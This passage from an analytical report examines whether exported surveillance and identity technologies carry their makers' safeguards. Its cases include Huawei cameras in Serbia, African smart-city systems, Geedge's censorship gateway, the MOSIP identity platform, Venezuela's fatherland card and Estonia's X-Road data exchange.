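Belgrade is a better test of the equipment because the government bought a Huawei system, wanted to use it for facial recognition and met organised resistance. Officials announced the purchase in 2019. The contract was secret and had no prior legal basis, according to the citizen journalism network Global Voices. The think tank CEPA recounts that researchers filed freedom of information requests and pieced the project together from Huawei's web pages, which disappeared after the researchers alerted the public.

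Serbian data protection law required the interior ministry to assess the system's impact on privacy. Three civil society groups, including the Belgrade Centre for Security Policy, examined the assessment and concluded that it met neither the formal nor the substantive requirements. The data protection commissioner then confirmed their findings, according to Statewatch's *Serbia*. The groups called on the ministry to suspend the project, but the police still went on to install several thousand cameras.

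The ministry next tried to change the law. In September 2021 it published a police bill with wider powers to use facial recognition, then dropped it two weeks later, as University of Lodz's *What’s next for Huawei’s Safe City project in Belgrade?* (2021) describes. The SHARE Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed the withdrawal and asked for a moratorium on biometric surveillance, which identifies people by their faces or other bodily features. A second bill appeared in December 2022, and the government withdrew it too after protests at home and abroad. Andrej Petrovski of SHARE told the broadcaster RFE/RL that the authorities "first bought the equipment and then tried to legalize it".

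The campaign denied the police a legal basis for facial recognition, but it did not remove the cameras. Serbia had still not legalised biometric surveillance by June 2024, yet the authorities kept installing cameras, according to Biometric Update, a trade news site. Officially, the cameras only record ordinary video, but they came with facial recognition, and outsiders cannot easily check whether anyone has switched it on. This makes the prohibition much weaker than one where a regulator can inspect compliance.

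As of 2026, Serbia still seems not to have passed a law authorising facial recognition in public spaces. On 24 July the Belgrade city assembly had a public-private partnership for an "integrated security system" on its agenda (Stevanović, 2026, *Skupština Beograda danas o uspostavljanju integrisanog bezbednosnog sistema*). Five days earlier Nikola Jovanović, who heads the Centre for Local Self-Government, had objected that nobody had debated the plan and that the city had no powers over public security (Zivanovic, 2026, *Jovanović (CLS): Ne postoji zakonski osnov da o bezbednosti u Beogradu brinu*). If the partnership goes ahead, it could put cameras under an arrangement that the dispute over the national police bills did not cover.

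Serbia is also planning two national laws. Vreme's *Veštačka inteligencija po srpskoj meri* reports that an AI law modelled on the European Union's is due by the end of the year, and examines how far the borrowed rules can work in Serbia. Glavonjić's *Da li najavljeni zakon može da 'očisti' policiju Srbije od kriminala?* reports that the government announced a new police law after Belgrade's police chief was arrested on suspicion of covering up a murder. The law's declared purpose is to punish officers who take part in crime, but the ministry has twice tried to put its biometric powers in a police law.

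### Smart cities in 11 African countries

Researchers from the African Digital Rights Network looked for similar patterns in Algeria, Egypt, Kenya, Mauritius, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe. They studied systems that watch public spaces through facial or number plate recognition. The Institute of Development Studies (IDS) published their survey in March 2026. Tony Roberts and Wairagala Wakabi edited it, with funding from the Open Society Foundations.

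The 11 governments have spent at least $2 billion on this technology. Nigeria spent more than $470 million, Mauritius $456 million and Kenya $219 million, together more than half the known total. The true figure is higher because the researchers found no amounts for two of the countries and only incomplete accounts for the other nine, according to Inter Press Service's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026). Most of the products came from Chinese companies, but Korean, Israeli and American firms also sell such systems in Africa. The loans behind many projects require governments to buy Chinese equipment and services, according to passages of the study quoted by ADF Magazine, which the US military publishes.

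The legal findings are bleak:

- Almost none of the countries have a dedicated law on public cameras, facial recognition or AI, according to Biometric Update's *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks*.
- No government assessed the risks to human rights before it installed its system, according to the law firm CMS in CMS's *AI-Enabled Mass Surveillance in Africa* (2026).
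- All 11 countries lack adequate means of redress for people harmed by errors or abuse.

The study recommends independent oversight bodies, open procurement, and laws that define permitted uses and require a judge's approval for some kinds of monitoring. Uganda's experience suggests that requiring a judge's approval will achieve little without independent oversight and open procurement.

The evidence on how governments use these systems is weaker than the evidence on law and spending. In an interview, CIVICUS's *AI* (2026), Wakabi says that Uganda and Zimbabwe use facial recognition to suppress dissent. The institute's own announcement reports only that government critics in Zimbabwe fear such targeting. The evidence from Mozambique is that cameras stand where the opposition is strong. That is suspicious, but opposition areas are often cities, where any police force would put cameras first.

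The researchers found no compelling evidence that the systems reduce crime or terrorism. Roberts says no country had tried to measure their effectiveness, so this finding mostly reflects a lack of data. The figures that do exist don't support the sales claims. Huawei claimed that crime fell by 46% in 2015 in the Kenyan areas its systems covered, but CSIS points out that Kenya's police recorded a smaller fall in Nairobi and a slight rise in Mombasa.

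Weak rules are as common as Chinese equipment among the surveyed countries, so the survey cannot separate their effects. Comparing countries within the group would help. Mauritius has spent nearly as much as Nigeria on a far smaller population, and it has a much longer record of competitive elections than Uganda. If police in Mauritius use their cameras less against opponents despite the same gap in the law, courts, elections or the press may be protecting people there.

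### A censorship system configured for each client

Geedge Networks, a Chinese company founded in 2018, sells governments a system for controlling internet traffic. One of its founders is Fang Binxing, known as the father of China's Great Firewall. In September 2025, researchers and newspapers published findings from more than 100,000 leaked internal Geedge documents, which show in unusual detail what a supplier delivers and what it leaves to the client.

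Geedge's main product, the Tiangou Secure Gateway, sits inside the networks of major telephone companies and can scan, filter or block almost all of a country's internet traffic. Separate software lets security agencies search for people who use virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's traffic from the network, and issue new blocking rules based on the results. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, describes these products as parts of China's domestic system repackaged for sale. Geedge has run pilots or full deployments in Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar, as well as in Chinese provinces.

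Geedge tailored the censorship rules to each region, according to Lantern, a maker of software for getting around censorship, in its summary of an analysis by the research group InterSecLab. Clients do not receive a copy of China's list of banned websites. Unlike Akrich's lighting kit, which came with its wires already cut to length, the Geedge system lets the buyer make the most important choice, which is what to block. A client could in principle block only fraud sites, but the system makes a wide range of policies easy to carry out.

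In Myanmar, the activist group Justice For Myanmar alleges that the gateway runs in 26 data centres, that 13 telecoms companies and partners helped deploy it, and that it can monitor about 33.4 million users. The military government's cyber security centre manages the whole system, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Myanmar*. With central control, one office can change a rule everywhere without each company's cooperation, so company employees lose the chance to ask for a court order.

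Company files are strong evidence of what Geedge sold and how it set the system up, but weaker evidence of what each government did with it. For Myanmar, outside measurements provide some of the missing evidence. Access to Psiphon, a popular tool for avoiding censorship, was "highly limited" from June 2024 to March 2025, according to data cited in another Lantern summary.

### Did the same governments use Western equipment differently?

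Comparing suppliers under one government holds the local institutions roughly constant. If Western products came with effective limits, the same police force should have used them with more restraint. Three governments that appear above have bought from both sides:

| Government | Western or Israeli supply | Chinese supply |
|---|---|---|
| Uganda | FinFisher, Anglo-German spyware, placed in hotel Wi-Fi to get into the phones of politicians, journalists and activists | Huawei technicians, who reportedly opened an opposition leader's chats |
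| Serbia | Phone-unlocking tools from the Israeli company Cellebrite, used on activists and journalists | Huawei cameras with facial recognition, officially not in use |
| Pakistan | Traffic inspection equipment from the Canadian company Sandvine, used for web monitoring | Geedge's gateway, used for the same purpose |

None of the three treated Western or Israeli products more gently. In Serbia, the evidence of abuse is stronger for these products than for Huawei's cameras. SHARE Foundation reports that Amnesty International documented the unlawful use of spyware and forensic tools on activists. There is no comparable proof that police have used the Huawei cameras to identify anyone. In a notice, SHARE said it had confirmed that at least 14 people in Serbia, including student activists and a member of parliament, were spyware targets in 2026, the largest documented wave there so far. The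 difference probably has less to do with the suppliers' values than with visibility, since thousands of cameras on lamp posts attract a campaign, while an officer can unlock a detained activist's phone out of public view.

The suppliers differed in what they could provide, however. FinFisher could reach only devices that joined the infected networks, and it could not read encrypted messages. One Ugandan official told Parkinson and colleagues that the Israeli training was short and less sophisticated than what the Chinese provided. Geedge gave the governments of Kazakhstan, Ethiopia and Myanmar new capabilities, according to The Globe and Mail's *Leaked files show a Chinese company is exporting the Great Firewall’s censorship* (2025). A supplier that sends engineers and customizes the system for the client can therefore increase repression even where the government already intended it.

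These comparisons have their own selection problem because journalists and activists investigate abuse, so lawful police use of FinFisher or Huawei cameras is unlikely to become known. Three governments are also too few to show that the supplier's country never matters. But the wider market also suggests that the supplier's country matters little. Nigeria, Ghana, Morocco, Malawi and Zambia together spend at least $1 billion a year on surveillance contracts with American, British, European, Israeli and Chinese companies, according to the Institute of Development Studies' *African nations spending $1bn a year on harmful surveillance* (2023). On similar grounds, Jili (2026) argues in *Why US Warnings About Chinese Technology Fall Short* that Chinese systems are part of a global trade in intrusive tools and that treating them as an exceptional threat overlooks this.

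Surveillance products often combine technology from several suppliers. Huawei has listed the American company Johnson Controls and the Australian firm iOmniscient as Safe City partners. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *China exports censorship tech to authoritarian regimes* (2025), the investigation of Geedge also found links to European firms, including the French group Thales, which replied that it had nothing to do with the product's surveillance function. After Sandvine left Pakistan, the national firewall reportedly kept using some of Sandvine's hardware alongside Geedge's technology.

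## Do the privacy protections in exported identity platforms survive adoption?

Identity platforms are a better test than cameras and traffic filters, which usually come with few privacy protections for a recipient state to switch off. The developers of MOSIP, the Modular Open Source Identity Platform, set out to protect the people it registers, and they publish their code and the principles they want governments to follow. By the end of 2025, MOSIP had 29 partner countries and more than 161 million registered users, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding MOSIP* (2026).

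Most of MOSIP's privacy protections work when the platform reaches the adopting government. But that government can change nearly all of them, and outsiders seldom learn whether it has. In Morocco and the Philippines, the strongest protection comes from national law, some of which is older than the platform.

### From Aadhaar to MOSIP

India launched Aadhaar in 2009. It is now the largest identity system in the world, with more than a billion people enrolled. It gives each resident a random 12-digit number, which a central database links to the person's name, date of birth, gender, address, photograph, ten fingerprints and scans of both irises. A ration shop can send a customer's number and fingerprint to the system to check whether they match.

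The privacy record of Aadhaar, India's identity system, is poor. *Digital National ID systems*, a comparison by the British campaign group Privacy International, cites a list of data breaches between February 2017 and May 2018 that has almost 40 entries. Some of the leaks exposed people's religion, caste or bank details. The government also made enrolment a condition for many welfare schemes, and Privacy International links the resulting loss of food rations to several deaths. Enrolment began in 2010, six years before India had an Aadhaar law and 13 years before it had a general data protection law.

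Other governments wanted a similar system, but Aadhaar's code was closed. In 2018 the International Institute of Information Technology in Bangalore launched MOSIP as an open alternative, with money from the Gates Foundation and other donors. *Lessons Learned* (Hariharan, 2024) describes how MOSIP imitates Aadhaar's main design features in a form that both small and large countries can run. The code is free, but a government still needs scanners, servers and engineers.

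### One person's path through the system

Suppose a market trader called Almaz registers in a country that runs MOSIP. At the enrolment centre, an operator types in her details and captures her fingerprints, irises and face. The program explains how the state will use the data and asks for her consent before it continues, according to MOSIP's *Privacy*. If years of manual work have worn her fingerprints smooth, the operator can record an exception. MOSIP encrypts the finished record. Some scanners also encrypt the data as they capture it, while cheaper security designs encrypt it later, so this protection depends on which devices the government bought.

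The government also decides which data the operator collects, by listing the fields in a file called the ID schema. MOSIP's document *ID Schema* recommends keeping the fields to a "usable minimum" to avoid profiling, but nothing enforces this. The head of Uganda's registration authority told Biometric Update that MOSIP comes with 10 fields and that Uganda's version has up to 150.

Next, the system checks whether Almaz has registered before. It compares her name, date of birth and gender with existing records, then sends her biometrics to a separate matching engine, which compares them with everyone else's (a 1:N search). The engine receives no name or application number, according to MOSIP's *ABIS*, and MOSIP keeps the table that links reference numbers to people. When the engine reports a match, an official has to decide whether the two records belong to the same person.

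A wrong match can delay or block an honest applicant. India's identity authority aimed for a false positive rate of 0.0025%, based on a trial with 40,000 people. This rate is the share of searches that return a wrong match, so a million searches would wrongly flag 25 people. Privacy International concludes that each Indian would match more than 17,000 others because it applies the rate to each pair of records instead. The rate tends to rise as the database grows, because each search makes more comparisons, so a small trial is a poor guide to a national system.

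Almaz then receives a permanent number. Its digits are random, so no one can learn anything about her from them. She can also get virtual IDs, which are substitute numbers that expire or that she can cancel. MOSIP's *Identifiers* describes another substitute, a token that identifies her to only one organisation. Two shops that hold different tokens for her cannot use them to combine their records.

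When Almaz opens a bank account, the bank sends her number or a virtual ID along with a fingerprint or a one-time code. This is authentication, a 1:1 match against her record alone. Depending on the policy that the system's operator sets for each organisation, the bank may receive only a yes or no, or some of her data. She can lock authentication to stop others using her identity, and can look up past uses.

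MOSIP's own documents differ on consent at this step. *DPI Safeguards* (2025) describes a design that mandates explicit consent before any sharing. *ID Authentication*, the technical manual, describes a weaker design, which has a place to record consent and can be extended to verify it "if needed". MOSIP's newer login service has a built-in consent screen, so the protection depends on how the bank connects.

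In the table below, a protection is "fixed" if the operator can't avoid it without rewriting the code or adding a workaround, "default" if a setting can change it, and "optional" if someone has to choose it.

| Step | Protection | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | Encrypted records | Fixed |
| Enrolment | Encryption at the moment of capture | Optional, depends on the scanner |
| Enrolment | Consent screen | Default |
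| Enrolment | Few data fields | Default |
| Duplicate check | No names in the matching engine | Fixed |
| Issue of number | Random digits | Fixed |
| Issue of number | Virtual IDs | Optional |
| Issue of number | Separate token for each organisation | Default |
| Authentication | 1:1 matching only | Fixed |
| Authentication | Limits on the data returned | Set by policy for each organisation |
| Authentication | Verification of consent | Optional in the core service |
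| Authentication | Lock and usage history | Optional, the person has to use them |

The 1:1 rule is weaker than it seems. Hariharan writes that MOSIP does not allow 1:N searches, so police cannot use it to identify a fingerprint from a crime scene. That is true of the authentication service, but the duplicate check requires a 1:N search, so a country that runs it already has a system that could identify the fingerprint. The government would need to connect the police to the matching engine and look up the result in MOSIP's table. It controls both the engine and the table, and may not have to alter MOSIP's code, because the engine is a separate product.

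### Principles without a penalty

MOSIP's developers know that software alone is not enough. In their country engagement principles, they ask governments to provide universal coverage without discrimination, a comprehensive legal framework for privacy, independent oversight and a way to settle grievances. They also advise governments to let people choose whether to enrol.

These principles are part of the agreement that MOSIP signs with a country, but Hariharan reports that they have no legal force. He compares MOSIP to a car maker, which can recommend how to drive but cannot police the roads. MOSIP tells prospective partners that governments have ["complete agency and ownership"](MOSIP) over how they customise their systems.

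A government can also start adapting the code without an agreement with MOSIP. The head of Ethiopia's identity programme told Biometric Update that his engineers downloaded the code, set up a test system and began rewriting parts of the code before the programme had any formal relationship with MOSIP.

MOSIP's licence, the Mozilla Public License 2.0, allows adopters to remove the platform's privacy protections. Anyone may run the code for any purpose and change it. The licence for Milestone's video software ends if the buyer abuses human rights, but MOSIP's has no such clause. People who pass a changed version to others must publish the files they changed. A ministry that runs its version on its own servers does not distribute it, so it can delete the consent screen, the usage history or the 1:1 rule without telling anyone.

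Open code benefits privacy because independent experts can search it for flaws and hidden functions, whereas with Aadhaar the public has to trust the operator's description. But experts can inspect only the published code, and a country's own version may differ. For example, MOSIP's original rule was to give an ID to everyone in the territory, but Uganda added a module that applies the constitution's citizenship rules and sends applicants who fail them to a manual check. Uganda gives citizens one kind of number and foreigners another, so people who cannot document their citizenship face an obstacle that a reader of the public code would not see.

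### What the 2025 safeguards study assessed

In September 2024 the United Nations released the Universal DPI Safeguards Framework, voluntary guidelines for digital public infrastructure (DPI), the shared government systems for identity, payments and data exchange. The Universal DPI Safeguards Initiative lists the framework's nine foundational principles, which include doing no harm, upholding the rule of law and providing effective remedies.

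A year later MOSIP published a study of its own alignment with the DPI Safeguards. Biometric Update's *MOSIP says fully aligned with UNDP’s DPI Safeguards initiative* reports that three of the four authors worked for MOSIP and the fourth for a partner organisation, Artha India Research Advisors. They compared MOSIP's platform, processes and practices with the framework's 43 recommendations for technology providers and found that it met more than 30. As many as 12 recommendations remained, so the "fully aligned" in the article's title is too generous. MOSIP lists regular compliance audits and better tools for people to manage consent among the work still to do.

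The authors' employer is a reason for caution, but the study's scope is a bigger one. Most of its evidence concerns features such as encryption, virtual IDs and consent screens. This evidence can show that a protection comes with the software, but not whether Ethiopia switched it on or whether a Moroccan official respects it. Those depend on the deployment, and MOSIP assigns responsibility for full compliance to the implementing country and its technical partners. The revised framework contains about 300 recommendations for the various authorities involved, and a software team could not carry out most of them on a government's behalf.

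An outside certificate has a similar limitation. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, which maintains a register of open technology for development, certifies MOSIP after reviewing an application from MOSIP's own staff. A first reviewer failed it on "Privacy & Applicable Laws" in December 2023, according to the review log on the Alliance's *MOSIP Modular Open Source Identity Platform*. Reviewers approved it the next month, after MOSIP sent clarifications. The process is therefore more than a formality, but it assesses only the product and its documents.

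Privacy International's *ID systems analysed* concludes that nothing guarantees governments will follow MOSIP's principles. Its example is a Moroccan plan for identity cards in Arabic and French that omitted Tamazight, the country's other official language. This example doesn't support the conclusion, because Morocco's police run that card separately from MOSIP. The conclusion still holds, however, and MOSIP's statements about who is responsible support it.

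MOSIP has pledged regular third-party audits of its code and of national deployments. An audit of a deployment would be far more informative than another comparison of features if the auditors could inspect the settings and publish their findings.

### Morocco, the Philippines and Ethiopia

The Council of Europe's draft guidelines on national digital identity treat a data protection law as a prerequisite. Three large adopters met that condition at different times.

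| | Morocco | Philippines | Ethiopia |
|---|---|---|---|
| General data protection law | 2009 | 2012 | 2024 |
| First enrolment on MOSIP | Pilot from December 2021 | October 2020 | Pilots from about 2021 |
| People registered | Over 23 million by 2026 | 75 million by early 2024 | Over 32 million by 2026 |
| Need to enrol | Required for social programmes | Law tells residents to register, with no penalty for staying out | Required for bank accounts, in stages |

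Morocco and the Philippines had privacy laws before MOSIP existed, so MOSIP's principles cannot have produced them. Ethiopia registered people for about three years before it passed its privacy law. MOSIP's principles may have contributed to that law, but so may the World Bank, which approved $350 million for the identity programme a few months before the law passed and could withhold much more than MOSIP could.

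The Philippine identity law of 2018 limits the data collected to basic details, such as name, birth, address and blood type, plus fingerprints, iris scans and a photograph. Ethiopia's core record is also short and has no field for ethnicity, which many older local cards displayed. The omission is valuable because soldiers there have detained people based on their ethnicity. Morocco keeps identity and welfare data in separate registers. One MOSIP-based register holds people's identities, and a second collects data on each household's living standards. The second exchanges data with the tax authority and with water, electricity and telephone companies, then computes a score that social programmes use to decide who qualifies.

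MOSIP's privacy features do not apply to that score. Even if Almaz's fingerprint matched and her data stayed encrypted, her family might still lose its benefits because of a high phone bill.

Morocco's official position is that enrolment is voluntary for the population but mandatory for anyone who wants social support, which leaves poor families little choice. Officials say the number is used only for social programmes, not for banking or telecommunications. Aadhaar had no such limit. Ethiopia, by contrast, is requiring its ID for more services. Its central bank began requiring the ID for new accounts in Addis Ababa in January 2025, so consent at enrolment offers little protection to someone who needs a bank account. The programme's head told Biometric Update that he expects to "create dependencies" across more public services.

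Identity systems can include people as well as exclude them. According to MOSIP, the UN refugee agency and the Ethiopian government began enrolling 77,000 refugees and asylum seekers in Addis Ababa, which gives them access to bank accounts, schools and business permits. In the Philippines, the most common complaint was that the state registered people much faster than it could print their cards, which left tens of millions waiting.

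The human rights centre at New York University's law school (CHRGJ 2022) argues that the digital ID model promoted by development bodies is increasingly causing severe and large-scale rights violations. Some of its strongest evidence comes from Uganda, where it estimated in 2021 that 23% to 33% of adults had no national ID card, although clinics and benefit offices required one. Uganda used a proprietary system at the time. When it later moved to MOSIP, it transferred about 28 million records, many from people who had enrolled long before MOSIP's consent screen was in place, and the government still decided which services should require the card. This kind of exclusion comes mainly from rules about who must show an ID, which a new platform does not change.

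The best-known leaks in Morocco and the Philippines hit systems other than the countries' MOSIP-based identity platforms. In 2023 the Philippine Statistics Authority, which runs the national ID, acknowledged a breach of a separate database on household poverty. In April 2025 hackers published the data of nearly two million employees from Morocco's social security fund. Neither incident shows that MOSIP's encryption failed, but that encryption cannot protect the copies of data that other agencies keep. Morocco's identity register alone has completed more than 47 million data-sharing transactions.

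Philippine law clearly protects registry data from police better than the software does. It forbids giving the data to anyone, expressly including police, security agencies and the armed forces, unless the person consents or a court orders disclosure for a compelling reason of public health or safety. The person must then be told within 72 hours. Morocco's data protection law exempts data collected for state security. Moroccan police also have little need for the MOSIP register, because they run the main national ID card, which is compulsory from the age of 16 and has its own biometrics. Ethiopia's telecoms regulator enforces the country's new data protection law, but has had little time to build a record.

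It is much harder to establish whether police obey these rules, because the governments hold the access logs. One protection seems to have passed the second check in Morocco, where people can view their authentication history on a public website. Ethiopia runs version 1.1.5 of MOSIP, which offers the same function according to MOSIP's manual, *Resident Services Functionality*, but this doesn't prove that Ethiopians can use it.

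### After the coups

Koné and Zahar record coups in three of MOSIP's partner states: Guinea in 2021, Burkina Faso in 2022 and Niger in 2023. A supplier that made respect for rights a condition of its help would have had good reason to review all three partnerships.

MOSIP does not appear to have announced any suspension. In March 2024 Hariharan still listed the three countries as running pilots, as did TechCabal's later article *Nigeria moves to replace its National ID system*. Such lists can be out of date, so work may have stopped without an announcement. Burkina Faso and Niger lost their places in a regional identity programme backed by the World Bank, but Biometric Update attributes that to their departure from ECOWAS, the West African bloc whose members the programme served.

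Biometric Update's *MOSIP seeks closer engagement with 16 African countries* quotes MOSIP's strategy chief, Arun Gurumurthy, as saying that MOSIP is "open to working with any government that shares our vision", which he described as secure and scalable identity systems. A military government could sincerely share that vision. Suspension would also have had a modest effect. A typical pilot registers two or three thousand people, and the team usually discards their data afterwards. MOSIP could withdraw its trainers and advisers, but the government would still have the code.

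### Venezuela's fatherland card

The Chinese company ZTE helped Venezuela build an identity system with a different purpose. In 2008 President Hugo Chávez sent officials to ZTE's headquarters in Shenzhen to study China's identity cards. Anthony Daquin, a security adviser who went with them, later told Reuters that the government came to see such a card as a way to monitor citizens. Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro, introduced the "fatherland card" around the start of 2017, in addition to the ordinary national ID.

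That year Venezuela hired ZTE for a $70 million project that included the card's database and a mobile payment system, Reuters reported in 2018. ZTE employees worked inside a unit of Cantv, the state telecoms company that manages the database. According to Cantv employees and screenshots, the records covered income, property, medical history, state benefits, social media use, party membership and whether a person had voted. About 18 million people, more than half the population, had the card by then, and the government linked it to subsidised food, pensions and other benefits. At the 2018 presidential election, ruling party stands near polling stations invited voters to scan their cards. A scan could record only that someone had turned up, not how they voted, but pensioners who depended on the card might not have been sure of that.

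ZTE's head in Venezuela said the company had sold servers and was developing the payment application, but had no part in how the government collected or used the data. MOSIP divides responsibility in much the same way. The two suppliers differ mainly in what they offered at the start. MOSIP provides a short default record, substitute ID numbers and a published set of principles, while ZTE helped its customer build the detailed file it wanted on each citizen.

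Those defaults matter most when a government has no strong wish to change them. Venezuela's government had such a wish, and the country had neither a general data protection law nor courts willing to confront the president. If it had chosen MOSIP, the government could have added a field for party membership as easily as Uganda added its own fields despite a recommendation to keep the number small.

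## Does Estonia's data exchange system bring Estonian accountability with it?

Governments that adopt MOSIP can change most of its privacy protections. X-Road, the Estonian system through which public bodies query each other's databases, looks like a more promising export because it normally produces a signed record of who asked for what. Estonia's information system authority, RIA, launched the first version in 2001. The Nordic Institute for Interoperability Solutions (NIIS), which Estonia, Finland and Iceland fund, now maintains the code, and anyone can download it.

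The record generally comes with the software, although an administrator can switch it off. It protects people only if someone outside the agency can read it and punish misuse. Estonia built that oversight separately, and it is still unfinished. Finland has comparable oversight, but it did not come from X-Road. There is no public evidence that adoption made officials in Piauí, Cambodia or Azerbaijan more accountable.

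### One address query

Suppose a clinic needs a patient's registered address. Its software can fetch the address from the population register, in a sequence that the software company Nortal outlines and that X-Road's *X-Road Architecture* (2015) specifies in more detail:

1. A nurse logs in to the clinic's own software. It adds her identity to the request and passes the request to the clinic's security server, which is its gateway to X-Road.
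2. The security server signs the request with the clinic's secret key, encrypts it and sends it directly to the register's security server. A certificate from an approved authority confirms that the key belongs to the clinic.
3. The register's server checks the signature and the certificate, and whether the register lets this clinic use the address service. The signed answer returns by the same route.
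4. Both servers log the exchange. A time-stamping authority then certifies that the log entries existed at a particular time.

The servers send new log entries for time-stamping in batches, by default once a minute, according to NIIS's *How Is the Time-Stamping Service Used in X-Road*. If time-stamping fails for too long (four hours by default), the server stops processing messages, so an organisation cannot keep exchanging data indefinitely without valid timestamps in its log.

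If the patient later complains that the clinic had no right to look her up, the clinic cannot easily deny making the query. Even if it deletes its own log, the register holds a copy of the request with the clinic's signature.

The log is less informative about people than about organisations. X-Road authenticates organisations and relies on the clinic's software to identify the nurse. If three nurses share a password, the log proves that the clinic requested the address but not which nurse did. It also cannot show whether the nurse needed the address for her work.

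An official who opens a record in their own agency's database may not use X-Road at all. The Estonian finance ministry's IT centre (RmIT) raised this problem in *Arvamuse avaldamine avaliku teabe seaduse muutmise seaduse väljatöötamiskavatsusele* (2025), its response to planned legislation. It wanted the tool that shows people who has viewed their data to cover these internal lookups as well as queries over X-Road.

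### Who can switch off the record?

Since version 7, X-Road has offered three logging settings, which NIIS's *Message Logging in X-Road 7* describes:

| Setting | What the server keeps | Can it serve as evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The whole message and its metadata | Yes |
| Metadata only | X-Road's message headers, without the content | No |
| Off | Nothing | No |

Full logging is the default, but the national operator can make metadata-only logging the default for all members. Only the administrator of a security server can switch its log off completely. Servers sign and encrypt messages whether logging is full, metadata-only or off, so a country can have a secure exchange that leaves no usable evidence. The record would then pass the first of the four checks, because it arrived, but fail the second, because nobody switched it on. If only the clinic turned off its log, the register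 would still have its own copy.

Organisations have legitimate reasons to log less. A full log contains the content of every message, so it takes up space and becomes another store of personal data to protect. By default, the server keeps signed records available for 30 days before archiving them, according to X-Road's *Signed Document Download and Verification Manual*, and each organisation then has to look after its own archive.

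The number of queries also makes misuse hard to find. Estonia's population register answered about 1.3 million requests a day between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Nortal's *Rahvastikuregister*, or almost one per resident per day. An auditor can search for odd patterns, such as a clinic looking up people who were never its patients, but the people looked up are often better placed to notice. The two organisations that exchanged the data hold the evidence, and X-Road's security architecture gives no third party access to it, so someone has to build a way for those people to see it.

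### What Estonia built around the record

Estonia limits who may query the population register. Public bodies can apply for access to carry out their duties, while people and companies must show a legitimate interest, according to the City of Tartu's *General information about the service*. The Data Protection Inspectorate, Estonia's regulator, can punish those who break the rules. In 2024 it fined the population-policy think tank Pere Sihtkapital €30,000 for requesting register data about women who had not had children, but a court annulled the fine in May 2025, according to Recording Law's *Estonia Data Privacy Laws*. The inspectorate has also fined individual officials and health workers for looking people up out of curiosity.

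A second safeguard is RIHA, a public register of the state's databases. It should let anyone find out which data an agency holds and on what legal basis, but it is incomplete. Sepp, Aas, Jakobson and colleagues (2026) report in *Avaliku teabe seaduse ja teiste seaduste muutmise seaduse eelnõu seletuskiri*, the explanatory memorandum to a government bill, that agencies often submit a database's documentation late or not at all. Agencies also frequently fail to register changes to the data they collect.

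The best-known safeguard is the data tracker on the state portal, which since 2017 has shown people which agencies have viewed their records. The tracker needs X-Road, but X-Road does not include it. According to RIA's *Data tracker*, RIA provides a specification and each database owner has to build its own tracker service. Joining has been voluntary, and *Andmejälgija muutub kõigile riigiasutustele kohustuslikuks* (Tähismaa, 2026) reports that only 22 of more than 300 state databases have done so.

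The University of Tartu research outline *Tracking personal data usage in Estonian information systems* lists possible gaps in Estonia's data tracker, even for databases connected to it. A patient may be unable to see which employee read their data, which fields they read or why. If a doctor checks for digital prescriptions and the patient has none, the tracker may not show the query.

On 26 November 2026 the cabinet approved a bill that would make the tracker compulsory, but parliament still has to pass it. The tracker would cover about 300 databases, including those of the police and the Internal Security Service, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026). The justice and digital affairs minister, Liisa Pakosta, said the tracker had already helped uncover several cases of misuse and a cyberattack. *When Police Searches Stay Hidden* (Teige,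 2026) explains that authorities could delay showing a query if disclosure might harm a criminal case or national security. People under surveillance would learn of it only after the proceedings had ended.

### When Estonian agencies broke the rules

Recent disputes over bank data show how much Estonia's accountability depends on people with the authority to intervene. Several agencies could obtain bank data through the enforcement register, an official database for matters such as debt collection. An inspection found that the Financial Intelligence Unit, which investigates money laundering, had used the register to obtain bank statements without an adequate legal basis or the account holders' consent. Pakosta suspended the unit's access in summer 2025. The suspension lasted more than a year, until parliament set out when the unit may request such data (Daily Baltic, *Parliament approves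 rules for financial intelligence unit to regain bank-data access*, 2026).

The Chancellor of Justice, an independent official who reviews whether laws and authorities respect the constitution, had argued that parliament should decide whether an agency could see bank statements. The finance minister called the suspension disproportionate. The unit's head said the suspension meant that if somebody defrauded a Finnish organisation and moved the money to an Estonian account, his staff could not tell Finland where it went next, according to Daily Baltic's *Money Laundering Data Bureau seeks powers back from parliament* (2026).

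The police and the Internal Security Service also lost access, for a different reason. The justice ministry had let investigators use the enforcement register on condition that, from 1 October 2026, people could see queries about their accounts in the data tracker. The tax board and bailiffs met the deadline, but the police and the security service missed it, and three weeks later the ministry ordered their access closed, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia suspends police agencies’ access to enforcement register* (2026). The head of the security service asked for access to be restored, arguing that the law does not require the tracker for national security work or security clearances and adding that his agency had stopped using the register for criminal cases, according to Daily Baltic's *Kapo seeks restored access to enforcement register* (2026).

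Few governments would cut off their own security service for missing a transparency deadline. Any X-Road operator can block an organisation, so other countries have the technical means to do so. Estonia also had a minister willing to block the police, an independent official who had objected to an earlier abuse, and a press that covered both disputes.

This oversight still misses some breaches or finds them late. In November 2026, Estonia's health data centre admitted that it had given police an ambulance record without a sufficient legal basis. The police had requested the record in September 2025, during proceedings over a firearms licence (Teige, 2026, *Estonia's Patient Privacy Breach*).

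### Why was it hard even among the Nordic countries?

Finland and Iceland run their own X-Road systems, and the Faroe Islands and Åland are partners of NIIS. These governments have strong courts, similar privacy laws and high public trust, so Estonian practices should travel to them more easily than to almost anywhere else.

*Estonia's digital diplomacy* (Hardy, 2024) examined this cooperation through ten interviews with officials and people in the technology industry, mostly in Estonia. Estonia and Finland have linked their systems, so an organisation in one country can use services in the other as if both belonged to the same network. Their tax boards and business registers agreed in 2019 to exchange data this way. The link can also carry medical data and support digital signatures across the border, which helps the many Estonians who work in Finland.

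Hardy identifies several difficulties:

- The countries differ in their laws, technical solutions and working practices. Earlier research that Hardy cites concluded that full alignment may be impossible and that it could be unclear how to settle disputes.
- Estonians trust their own state with their data, but a linked system also requires them to trust another state to follow the same procedures. An interviewee from the Estonian Defence League's circle of volunteers called connecting national systems "probably the hardest part".
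- Local habits persist. Estonia developed its services by trial and error, while Iceland has what Hardy calls a "zero-error" culture. Finland abandoned electronic voting after a poor trial, although Estonia has used it for years.

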